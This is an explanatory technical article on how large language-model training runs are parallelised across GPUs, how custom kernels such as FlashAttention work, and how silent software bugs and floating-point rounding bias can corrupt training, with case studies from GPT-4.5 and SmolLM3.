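# Reliability and verification of large-scale training software and GPU kernels

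## How a large training run works

Training software turns a large body of text and other data into a working AI model. For the largest models, it divides a single computation among thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and runs small, hand-tuned programs called kernels on each chip. Much of this code changes with every generation of hardware, and many of its errors make the model slightly or badly wrong without stopping the run. Reliability engineers try to keep the run going and its arithmetic correct. Verification is the narrower job of showing, by tests or by proof, that a program computes what its designers intended.

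### One training step

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters by repeating a cycle, which the Hugging Face guide *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step.

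In the forward pass, a batch of text runs through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of parameters, applies a few simpler functions and passes on the result. These intermediate results are called activations. The program then compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and computes one number from the comparison, the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p over the batch, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

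The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule to compute each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The activations have to stay in memory until the backward pass has used them. The optimizer then moves every parameter a small distance against its gradient. Adam, long the standard optimizer, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the move.

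Recent runs use roughly 4 to 60 million tokens per batch. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* cites a DeepSeek run of 14 trillion tokens at about 60 million per batch, or about 230,000 steps, and a mistake in the code for a step would be repeated in each of them.

### Why one GPU is not enough

Memory is the first limit a large training run hits. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes that training with Adam needs for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and Adam's two running averages. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 GB before counting activations, while an H100, a common data-center GPU from NVIDIA, has 80 GB. For Llama-405B, a 405-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives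 a total of about 12,865 GB, including 5,575 GB for activations. Programmers can reduce activation memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. They can also split the batch into micro-batches, run these one after another and average the gradients before the optimizer updates the parameters.

Time is the other constraint. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, according to *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a record of a lecture by the machine-learning engineer Horace He. *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, gives the peak speed of NVIDIA's B200 GPU as 2.25 quadrillion operations a second. Even at that speed, one B200 would need about three hours to train a 70-billion-parameter model for a single step of 60 million tokens.

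The 2-byte and 4-byte figures above refer to number formats. Computers store real numbers in floating point, as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a limited number of significant bits that set the precision.

| Format | Bytes | Significant bits | Exponent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| FP16 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| BF16 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| FP8 | 1 | 4 or 3, in two variants | 4 or 5 |

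BF16 covers the same range as FP32 with less precision. FP16 is more precise than BF16 but overflows at much smaller values. Most runs do the bulk of their arithmetic in BF16 because the hardware handles it faster than FP32 and the activations take half the space. They also keep an FP32 copy of the parameters, because a small update added to a BF16 number can be lost to rounding.

### Splitting the work

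A distributed run consists of many worker processes, or ranks, usually one per GPU. They exchange data through collective operations, in which a whole group of ranks takes part. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, a documentation page for its communication library NCCL, defines the ones that matter here. An all-reduce sums an array over all ranks and gives every rank the total. A reduce-scatter computes the same sum but gives each rank only one slice of it. An all-gather collects a slice from every rank and gives every rank the whole array. In an all-to-all, every rank sends a different piece of data to every other rank. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather has the same result as an all-reduce, and each moves half as much data as the all-reduce.

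| Form of parallelism | Each rank holds | Ranks exchange | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the whole model, part of the batch | gradients | all-reduce |
| Sharded data (ZeRO, FSDP) | a slice of the model, part of the batch | parameters and gradients | all-gather, reduce-scatter |
| Tensor | part of every matrix | partial results within each layer | all-reduce, or all-gather and reduce-scatter |
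| Pipeline | some of the layers | activations and their gradients | direct sends between neighbors |
| Expert | some of the expert sub-networks | tokens | all-to-all |

Data parallelism is the simplest form of parallelism, but it saves no memory. Every rank computes a gradient from its own share of the examples, the all-reduce combines them, and every rank then makes the same update. For correctness, Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, requires the gradient at each step to equal (1/B) Σ ∇L(xⱼ, Θ), the average over all B examples in the global batch, as it would on a single device, apart from rounding.

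ZeRO removes the duplication in three stages. It first divides the optimizer's data among the ranks, then the gradients too, then the parameters. In PyTorch, sharding all three is called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Just before a layer runs, an all-gather assembles its parameters on every rank, and each rank afterwards discards the slices it doesn't own. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 8 GPUs, Mehta calculates that full sharding cuts memory from 1,120 GB to 140 GB per GPU, excluding activations, and raises traffic from 245 GB to 368 GB per GPU per step. Since 140 GB is still too much for an H100, a real run would use more ranks. Mehta also calculates that sharding the gradients alone halves the traffic, but this omits the all-gather needed after each rank updates its own slice of the parameters, which brings the new values to the other ranks. With that included, the traffic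 equals that of plain data parallelism, which is the figure Rajbhandari and colleagues give.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across ranks. Suppose a layer multiplies an input X by a matrix A. One rank can hold the upper half of A and another the lower half. Each multiplies the matching columns of X by its half, and XA is the sum X₁A₁ + X₂A₂. Neither rank has the correct result until an all-reduce adds the two products. Because this communication happens inside every layer, engineers keep tensor parallelism within one machine, where the links between GPUs are fastest. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) advises adding forms of parallelism only when memory requires it, starting with plain data parallelism, then sharding, then tensor and pipeline parallelism.

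In pipeline parallelism, each set of GPUs holds a consecutive group of layers, and each batch is split into micro-batches that pass through the sets in turn. Some GPUs are idle at the start and end of every batch. The next batch cannot start during this idle time because the parameters must be updated first.

Expert parallelism splits the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across ranks. In these models, a small router sends each token to a few of many expert sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The ranks exchange tokens twice per layer, once to send them to their experts and once to return the results. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that these exchanges can take up to 60% of training time without optimization. Context parallelism, used for long texts, splits the sequence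 itself across ranks, which must communicate when tokens in different parts attend to one another.

Real runs combine these forms of parallelism. In one configuration from the same NVIDIA report, 256 GPUs run the attention layers with 4-way tensor, 2-way context, 8-way data and 4-way pipeline parallelism, while the expert layers on the same GPUs use 64-way expert parallelism. Every rank therefore belongs to several groups, and each gradient must be combined across the right one. NVIDIA's Megatron-Core marks expert parameters with a flag that exempts them from the ordinary all-reduce, then rescales their gradients by the ratio of two group sizes. A wrong flag or ratio would still produce gradients of the right shape, so a shape check would not catch the error. According to AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide*, correct results depend on matching ranks to the same group. NVIDIA warns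 that a collective can hang, crash or corrupt data if its ranks disagree about the amount or type of data.

### A GPU from the programmer's side

A kernel is a function that runs on a GPU. Launching it starts many threads, often millions, that all run the same code. Each thread uses its index to determine which data to process. *Programming Model*, a chapter in NVIDIA's guide to its GPU programming system, CUDA, describes how the hardware groups these threads. Thirty-two threads form a warp and execute instructions together. If only half of them meet an "if" condition, the other half stay idle while those instructions run. Several warps form a thread block, which runs on one of the GPU's multiprocessors. Blocks may run in any order, so with few exceptions a kernel is wrong if one block depends on another's result.

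A GPU has several levels of memory, and the fast ones are small. Each thread has private registers. The threads of a block share some on-chip memory, called shared memory, and all multiprocessors can access the large, off-chip global memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the A100, a GPU from 2020, has 40 to 80 GB of global memory with a bandwidth of 1.5 to 2 TB per second, and 192 KB of on-chip memory on each of its 108 multiprocessors, with a total bandwidth of about 19 TB per second.

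Threads that share memory need a way to wait for each other. The classic tool is the barrier, a point in the code that no thread of a block passes until all have reached it. Newer GPUs complicate this because they have units that work asynchronously, meaning that a thread issues an order and continues before the work is finished. Tensor cores multiply small matrices, and a separate copying unit moves data from global to shared memory. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern that fast kernels now follow. A producer warp orders copies of the next blocks of data while a consumer warp orders the tensor cores to multiply the current ones. The consumer must wait until its data has arrived, and the producer must not overwrite a buffer that the tensor cores are still reading.

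In one example of an error, the last stage of a kernel copies the product to global memory without waiting for the tensor cores to finish computing it. If they happen to finish before the copy, the output is right. Otherwise, the kernel copies memory that does not yet hold the answer. The same code and inputs can therefore give a right or wrong output depending on timing.

### Why teams write their own kernels

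Frameworks provide ready-made kernels for common operations. When these kernels run one at a time, each reads its input from global memory and writes its output back. Multiplying large matrices is usually compute-bound, meaning that the arithmetic takes longer than this memory traffic. Most other operations in a model, including sums and the softmax function, are memory-bound because the traffic takes longer. A fused kernel does several operations in one pass over the data, which avoids writing intermediate results to global memory and reading them back.

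FlashAttention is the best-known case. Attention is the operation by which each token draws on other tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value vector, and the vectors for a text of N tokens form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. The output is softmax(QKᵀ)V, where softmax turns each row of the N × N score matrix QKᵀ into positive weights that sum to one. The standard method writes the scores to global memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by V. FlashAttention loads small blocks of Q, K and V into on-chip memory and computes the output block by block, so it never stores the full score or weight matrix in global memory.

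The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row. For each row the kernel therefore keeps two running values: the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(x−m) over the scores x seen so far. Subtracting m prevents overflow. To merge two blocks it takes the larger maximum as m and computes

ℓ = e^(m₁−m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m) ℓ₂.

For example, a row might have the scores 1 and 3 in one block and 2 and 5 in the next. The first block gives m₁ = 3 and ℓ₁ = 1.135, and the second gives m₂ = 5 and ℓ₂ = 1.050. The merged sum is e⁻² × 1.135 + 1.050 = 1.203, the same as the sum computed from all four scores at once. The kernel rescales its partial output in the same way.

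For one GPT-2 model on an A100, memory traffic over the forward and backward passes fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although the number of arithmetic operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion. Dao and colleagues also proved that their algorithm returns exact attention in ideal arithmetic, but the proof does not cover rounding or the code that implements the algorithm.

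The code also keeps changing. According to PyTorch's developers, FlashAttention-3 did not work on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs because they dropped the tensor-core instructions it relied on. A Blackwell multiprocessor can do 8,192 tensor-core operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, so FlashAttention-4, which Zadouri and colleagues wrote for these GPUs, computes some exponentials with a polynomial on other units and skips rescaling where it can. It reaches 1,613 trillion operations per second, 71% of the peak. By September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah had a kernel that was 7.3% faster on average over 24 test cases, described in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026). It replaces the running maximum with a fixed shift in some cases and approximates exponentials in BF16. Each of these changes gains speed by altering the arithmetic,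 so someone has to check it again.

### From model code to chip

Several layers of software from different suppliers sit between the researcher's code and the hardware. Model code is usually written in Python for a framework such as PyTorch, often with a library such as Megatron-Core to handle parallelism. The framework records the operations so that it can run the backward pass, and picks a kernel for each one. Some kernels come from libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication or FlashAttention. Others come from a compiler, which can fuse operations automatically or translate kernels that people write in languages such as Triton and TileLang. On NVIDIA hardware, these compilers produce PTX, a documented low-level instruction set, and another compiler in NVIDIA's toolkit or driver turns PTX into machine code for the specific chip. The driver then loads and launches this code. Collective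 operations go through a separate communication library, which is NCCL on NVIDIA GPUs and RCCL on AMD GPUs.

An error can enter at any layer, and large developers replace more of these layers than one might expect. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model whose architecture would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations. The team replaced the vast majority of them with fused TileLang kernels and also wrote a single kernel that overlaps the expert layers' computation with the exchange of tokens.

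Training on text is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a reward function (code or another model) scores the attempts, and the optimizer changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A separate, faster program often generates the attempts, so two implementations of the same model have to agree.

### Crashes, silent errors and bad hardware

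A crash stops the run with an error message. Crashes are frequent at scale (Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter run had 419 interruptions in 54 days) and they waste time, but they are easy to notice. A hang also stops progress. Foreman describes a run at Argonne National Laboratory in May 2026 that logged nothing after its 37th step, although no error appeared and no process died. After half an hour, a watchdog program killed the job and restarted it on a changed set of machines.

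In a silent software error, the program keeps running but computes the wrong result. If a programmer left the factor e⁻² out of the softmax example above, the sum would come to 2.185 instead of 1.203. Every number would be finite and plausible, but the softmax weights would be too small by almost half, and the model would keep training and adapt to the mistake.

Silent data corruption has the same outward effect, but the code is right and the hardware computes or stores a wrong value. An ordinary software error recurs whenever the same code runs on the same input, on any GPU of that type, whereas an error from a defective chip shows up as a different result when a second chip repeats the work. A missing wait is harder to classify this way because it is a software error that can come and go with the timing, even on good hardware.

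## What goes wrong in training software, and why it goes unnoticed

Training frameworks are large programs whose features can be combined in many ways. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM has about 93,000 lines of core code and Microsoft's DeepSpeed has 94,000, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its SmolLM3 model. Sharding and four kinds of parallelism (tensor, pipeline, context and expert) can each be on or off, which gives 32 combinations before anyone chooses group sizes or number formats. Testing each feature alone can miss a fault that appears only when two are used together. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a fault in Megatron-LM. The attention code assumed that an array occupied one unbroken stretch of memory, which could be false when pipeline parallelism was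 on.

Programmers also keep rewriting the code for speed, often by making it do several things at once. Colossal-AI, a framework from the company HPC-AI Tech, collects gradients in a shared store called a bucket and exchanges them while other work continues. In one version, a process that had finished its exchange emptied the whole bucket, even though other processes might still need its contents. Yu and colleagues explain that this caused a crash or a wrong answer, depending on the timing.

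The software that training code depends on keeps changing. According to its release notes, PyTorch 2.12 (2026) ends support for one way of compiling sharded training, so anyone who relied on it has to edit their code. The release also moves some linear-algebra routines from the MAGMA library to NVIDIA's own libraries, which requires no edits but can affect users who depended on MAGMA's numerical behavior. A team can avoid such surprises by keeping its own copy of the code, but then it has to merge later improvements by hand. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) calls the burden of maintaining a modified copy the "fork tax."

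Most software tests compare an output with a known answer, but a large training run has no known answer to compare against. In principle, the right gradient is the one a single device would compute, but no single device can hold the model. Nobody knows in advance exactly what loss a new model should reach, either. Even routine choices, such as how a team packs documents into training sequences, can change the loss. A slightly high loss may therefore come from a bug or from the data, or it may not indicate a problem.

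### How gradient descent hides an error

If the true gradient is g but faulty code computes d and moves the parameters by −ηd, where η is a small step size, the loss changes by about −η(g·d). The loss still falls as long as g·d is positive, meaning the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. For example, if a gradient has 100 components of equal size and a bug flips the sign of 20 of them, the 80 correct components lower the loss and the other 20 raise it. The loss then falls at 60% of the proper rate, which on a graph looks like a slightly disappointing run.

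Adam almost completely hides mistakes that scale every gradient by the same constant. If a programmer forgets to divide the summed gradients by the number of ranks, say 8, the average gradient and the square root by which Adam divides it are both 8 times too large, so the update hardly changes. The error would show mainly in the logged gradient norm, or in how often the program clips the gradients.

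Errors that point in random directions do less harm than errors that always point the same way. Over n steps, independent random errors add up to roughly √n times the size of one error, while a constant error of the same size adds up to n times that size. In a run of 230,000 steps, the constant error's total is about 480 times larger. For this reason, an unnamed practitioner whose remarks appear in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* calls bias much worse than variance.

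In his secondhand example, the original GPT-4 run apparently went badly at first because its all-reduces added gradients in FP16. FP16 has 11 significant bits, so above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers. If you add 1 ten thousand times in FP16, the total stops at 2,048, about a fifth of the correct value, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. (The notes say it stops at 1,024, which is one bit too low.) Small gradients added to a large total disappear in the same way, and the error is always in the same direction.

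Some errors can even make the loss look better. A language model should predict each token only from the tokens before it. In a mixture-of-experts model, designers can let each expert choose the tokens it processes, which keeps the experts equally busy. But whether an expert chooses an early token may then depend on later tokens, so information about the future leaks into training and can lower the loss. The model can't use that information when it generates text, because the later tokens don't exist yet. The notes include a rumor that this leak explains the weak results of Meta's Llama 4.

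### What users and developers report

Two research groups have classified bugs reported on GitHub in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. Yu and colleagues published their study in June 2025. Ma, Zhan and colleagues published the larger study, *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, in December 2025. In both, two researchers labeled the reports by hand and a third settled disagreements.

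| | Yu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 308 | 849 |
| DeepSpeed / Colossal-AI / Megatron-LM | 168 / 131 / 9 | 496 / 305 / 48 |
| Selection | closed bug reports linked to a merged code fix | closed bug reports with no linked code change |
| Main symptoms | crash, incorrect functionality, build failure | during training: unexpected performance (22.0%), memory problems (19.6%), runtime errors (11.1%) |
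| Main causes | misuse of programming interfaces, incorrect implementation, configuration errors, missing checks on inputs or conditions | during training: misconfiguration (25.5%), incompatible components (18.9%), numerical or algorithmic problems (11.6%), code and kernel errors (11.1%) |
| Fixes | 48% took at most 10 lines, 20% more than 50 | 37.2% managed versions and dependencies, 31.9% adjusted distributed features, 10.1% revised code or logic |

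Much of the difference between the columns comes from how the studies selected problems. Yu and colleagues studied faults that developers repaired inside the frameworks. Ma and colleagues excluded those and kept the problems that users had to solve themselves, so it's no surprise that the most common fix was changing a version. Megatron-LM's nine bugs in the first study probably reflect how its developers handle GitHub reports more than the quality of its code.

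Ma and colleagues place 49.8% of the 849 problems in training and evaluation, 24.7% in installation, 10.1% in inference (running the finished model), 9.3% in setting up communication between devices and 6.0% in preparing data and models. Nearly all the communication problems (94.9%) were specific to distributed frameworks, as were 58.2% of those in training and evaluation. "Unexpected performance," the largest training category, includes slow runs and misleading logs, but also numerical instability and arrays that the framework had only partly filled.

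Some of the bugs are silent errors in the strict sense, because a run can continue despite them. In Colossal-AI, a data loader kept serving the same prompts instead of new ones. In DeepSpeed, two lines of code in the wrong order made the optimizer use a default learning rate, which controls the size of each update, instead of the one the user had scheduled.

Finding the cause of a bug tends to be harder than fixing it. Yu and colleagues found that almost every type of cause could lead to a crash, wrong output, a failed build or poor performance, so the symptom narrows the search very little. In one DeepSpeed case, a mix-up between FP16 and BF16 in the communication between ranks produced infinite gradients, but users suspected the warning code because they saw warnings from a feature they had switched off. Another bug appeared only with a large model on eight 80 GB GPUs and a terabyte of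 main memory, and a user could not reproduce it on a smaller machine.

About 6% of the bugs in that study stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments. In Ma and colleagues' sample, the harder quarter of bugs stayed open for over 67 days and drew more than six comments. The largest repairs were slow too. Colossal-AI's developers needed nearly five months and 1,775 lines of code to make one basic data type support operations that change it in place.

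These counts probably understate the share of errors that are silent, by an unknown amount. A crash is obvious, but a wrong gradient is counted only if somebody suspects it, traces it and files a report. Both groups also studied only open-source frameworks, and many of the largest runs use private ones.

### A rare fault in torch.sum

In April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded conversation about training GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. One of the bugs the team described was in torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds up the numbers in an array.

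The run had several open problems whose symptoms seemed unrelated. OpenAI had built tools to tell hardware faults from software faults, which can cause similar symptoms, but the cause remained unclear. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes, according to quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the recording. Hamamoto (2026), in *Behind GPT-4.5*, adds that the team had first suspected its own, more complex kernels. That was a reasonable guess, because thousands of other teams use torch.sum every day, while few people outside OpenAI would have run its kernels.

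An engineer then read the code and noticed a path in the function that OpenAI's run reached but most users' runs never do. Hamamoto writes that the fault appeared only with certain distributions of data on that path and made the function access the wrong memory. As a test, the engineers changed the faulty line, and the whole group of problems went away.

A wrong memory address can cause different symptoms. If the address lies outside the memory the program has reserved, the GPU reports an illegal access and the run crashes. If it points to another array, the function adds in numbers that don't belong there and training continues. The same bug could therefore fit both Hamamoto's summary of the recording, which mentions the bad memory access, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, which describes silent correctness failures.

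The crashes came only once in hundreds or thousands of steps, so a team could have restarted from the last checkpoint each time. If OpenAI had done this, it would have kept training despite any wrong sums that did not cause a crash. None of the accounts includes an estimate of how much those sums affected the model.

### The SmolLM3 restart

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, had the opposite experience with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The only symptom was mild and never appeared in the training logs. The company planned to train the model on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100 GPUs for about a month.

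The first launch failed in more visible ways. Speed dropped within hours because the storage system was evicting training data that the run still needed. The team copied the data onto each machine, but the drops continued and grew sharper when the configuration specified more steps. The cause was the data loader, which built an index that grew with the length of the run. The problem had barely appeared with a planned length of 32,000 steps, but the real run had about 3 million. The team switched to an older loader, but it read long files in order, so one poor file could fill a whole batch and make the loss jump. The team then reshuffled the data and relaunched.

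The next two days went smoothly. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the model's test scores with those of SmolLM2, an earlier 1.7-billion-parameter model, at the same point in its training. The new model scored worse, although it was larger and had better data. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but too slowly.

The team had already tested its changes to the architecture and the data one by one, so few possible causes remained. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 had been small enough to train without. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the SmolLM3 recipe twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The model trained with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower test scores.

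The fault was in the starting values of the parameters. Training begins from random numbers, and a program generates these from a number called a seed, so that the same seed always gives the same sequence. Every rank in a tensor-parallel group had the same seed. A typical layer has two matrices, A and B, and with two ranks it computes

f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂,

where f is a simple nonlinear function and each rank holds one half of each matrix. If both ranks draw the same random numbers, A₁ equals A₂ and B₁ equals B₂, and the result is just 2f(XA₁)B₁. The layer then does the work of one half as wide. Equal halves also get equal gradients, so in exact arithmetic the optimizer would never separate them, though small differences between the ranks can do so in practice. This fits what the team saw, a 3-billion-parameter model that performed much like one with 1.7 billion.

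Adding each rank's number to the seed fixed the bug, and the two small models, one trained with tensor parallelism and one without, then matched. Hugging Face says the team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted the run from the beginning. The restart discarded two days of training on 384 GPUs, or about 18,000 GPU-hours. Continuing would have wasted more, since the likely result was a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost. The finished model outperformed Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, two open models of similar size, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025).

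The earlier experiments used tensor parallelism but missed the bug because they compared 3-billion-parameter designs only with each other. Every design had the same fault, so the better ones still came out ahead. Only a comparison with a model outside that set could reveal the bug. Without SmolLM2's saved checkpoints to compare against, the team would have seen the loss falling and had no particular reason to suspect a problem.

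### Whether the list of causes is finite

*Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* discusses whether training runs fail in a handful of ways that a laboratory can learn to prevent, or whether new ways will keep appearing as runs grow. The practitioner quoted in the notes expects new ones, because numerical error alone can arise in so many ways. Hugging Face's team also writes that, after many runs, each one still surprises them in a new way.

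The bug studies partly support the other side. Ma and colleagues built their categories from half of their reports and tested them on the other half in five rounds. They added 16 kinds of symptom and 18 kinds of cause, but none in the last round. Four kinds of fix covered about 90% of the cases with a known cause. But the categories are so broad that "Flawed code implementation and kernel error" could describe both the torch.sum fault and the SmolLM3 seed fault. Knowing the category would not have helped either team find its bug.

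Larger runs also expose existing faults. A fault that occurs once in a billion GPU-steps would appear about once in 2.6 million steps on 384 GPUs, perhaps once in an entire run. On 100,000 GPUs, it would appear every 10,000 steps. The torch.sum bug fits this pattern because it was already in PyTorch when OpenAI's run hit it. So does the data loader that failed only when the run was long. Other problems come with new code. GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than any one of OpenAI's clusters had, so the company had to change how it stored and moved the run's state.

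A team can probably work through most of the problems in its training software if the scale and the software stay the same. Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI's newer system could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability. But leading developers rarely stay at one scale for long, and they replace kernels and frameworks as they grow. A list of past bugs is still useful if each entry becomes an automatic check. For instance, comparing the starting weights on two ranks takes little compute and would have exposed the SmolLM3 bug before the first training step. Hugging Face's team hadn't thought to test tensor parallelism because its earlier results had made sense.

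## Telling rounding error from a bug

Comparing two ranks' starting weights gives a clear answer because the weights are either identical or different. Most comparisons between programs are less clear because computers round after almost every operation, and two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order often get slightly different totals. An engineer who finds that a new kernel's output differs from the old one's by 0.1% has to work out whether rounding can explain the gap.

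### Why the order of a sum matters

BF16 has eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1 in BF16, from left to right. The first sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds a tie to the neighbor whose last bit is zero, here 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again for the same reason. If the program adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258, the correct answer. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative: the grouping of the terms can change the result.

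Kernels routinely regroup sums because they split them among threads and blocks. Programmers can fix the order of addition so that a program repeats its results exactly, but a different kernel will usually add in a different order.

Two chips can also work as designed and still produce results that differ in the last bits, because they round differently. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's PTX documentation, which leaves the order of addition and the rounding in tensor cores "unspecified," so researchers have to infer the rules by running chosen inputs through the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) used this method and found that tensor cores cut off the lowest bits when they line up numbers for addition, instead of rounding to the nearest value. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) found that AMD's CDNA 3 chips round down, toward minus infinity,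 at one stage of the same operation.

### How large rounding error can get

The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error that rounding to the nearest number can cause. With p significant bits it is 2⁻ᵖ, or about 0.4% for BF16. Hallman and Ipsen (2022), in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation*, give this limit for a sum of n terms:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ h u (1 + u)ʰ (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

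Here h is the largest number of additions that any one term goes through. If a program adds the terms one by one, h is n − 1. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, h is log₂ n, rounded up. When hu is small, the factor (1 + u)ʰ is close to 1, so the limit is roughly hu.

The worst case requires every rounding error to have the same sign. Random errors that average zero partly cancel, so their total grows with √h instead of h. The table gives both estimates for 10,000 terms, as a share of the sum of the terms' absolute values. The random-error column uses √h × u, without the constant factor that a formal guarantee would add.

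| Format | u | One by one, worst case | One by one, random errors | In pairs, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000006% | 0.06% | 0.0006% | 0.00008% |
| FP16 | 0.05% | over 100% | 5% | 0.7% |
| BF16 | 0.4% | over 100% | 39% | 6% |

If positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the exact sum is much smaller than the sum of their absolute values, so the same rounding error is a larger share of the result. In BF16, 256 + 1 − 256 comes to 0 instead of 1.

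Rounding errors are not random in the earlier example of adding 1 ten thousand times, where an FP16 total stops at 2,048. A BF16 total stops at 256. An FP32 total reaches exactly 10,000 because it would stop only at 16,777,216. Each limit is 1/u. Adding in pairs avoids the problem even in BF16, where it gives 9,984, the closest BF16 number to 10,000. Hallman (2021), in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, saw a milder form with random terms between −1 and 1, where the rounding errors became biased toward zero once the running total passed 1/u.

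The story about GPT-4's FP16 all-reduces in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* is hearsay. Rounding can stop an FP16 sum from growing, but an all-reduce adds only one number per rank, so this would take thousands of ranks with gradients of similar size and the same sign. With fewer ranks, the sum would lose only some of its low bits.

### Why a constant error does more harm

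A constant error accumulates faster than a random one, as the comparison of n with √n showed, and it is also harder to train away. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, studied gradient descent in which every gradient contains a random error with variance σ² and a bias of size ζ. In the simplest case, the average squared gradient over T steps is at most

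2F/(Tγ) + γLσ² + ζ²,

where F is the distance of the starting loss from its minimum, γ is the step size and L measures how quickly the gradient changes. This average should approach zero as training settles. More steps shrink the first term, and a smaller step size shrinks the second, which comes from the random error. Neither helps with ζ².

A large enough bias can reverse the direction of training. If the true slope is 1 and the bias is −2, the program computes a slope of −1 and moves uphill at every step, whatever the step size.

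Some biases are fairly harmless. Ajalloeian and Stich show that training still converges, only more slowly, if the bias always stays below a fixed fraction of the true gradient. *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias* (2022) finds that, for convex problems, rounding with a small bias in the direction of descent can converge faster than stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with odds that make the average error zero. Both analyses cover plain gradient descent, not Adam. They suggest that engineers should worry most about a bias that does not shrink with the gradient and does not tend to point in the direction of descent.

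### How rounding in attention can ruin a run

For more than two years, people who trained GPT-2 with FlashAttention in BF16 reported that the loss could explode after several thousand steps. Standard attention and FP32 avoided the explosion but were slower. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced the explosion to biased rounding. They recorded the order of the data in a failing run and replayed it, so their experiments differed only in the arithmetic.

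The problem enters through a shortcut in the backward pass. For each token, FlashAttention needs a number called δ. It multiplies the attention output O, element by element, by the gradient of the loss with respect to O, and adds up the products. The forward pass has saved O in BF16, so any rounding error in O carries over into δ. Qiu and Yao describe the following chain:

1. Softmax subtracts the largest score in a row before taking exponentials. If two tokens tie for the largest score, both get a weight of exactly e⁰ = 1, before the division that makes the weights sum to one.
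2. The kernel multiplies the weights by the value vectors and adds up the results. A weight of 1 leaves a BF16 value unchanged, and in some positions of the vector nearly all the values are negative. The sum of two such values can need nine significant bits, one more than BF16 has. If the ninth bit is 1, the sum lies halfway between two BF16 numbers, and tiny negative contributions from other tokens push it just past halfway. It then rounds away from zero. In one case, −4.70399 became −4.71875. If the ninth bit is 0, the error has the opposite sign but is much smaller, so O comes out too negative on balance.
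3. The gradient with respect to O also tends to be negative in those positions. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so δ comes out too large.
4. Each error in δ adds a matrix to the gradient of the query weights, which are the parameters that produce the query vectors. These matrices are very similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors keep pushing the weights the same way. The weights grow until the loss explodes.

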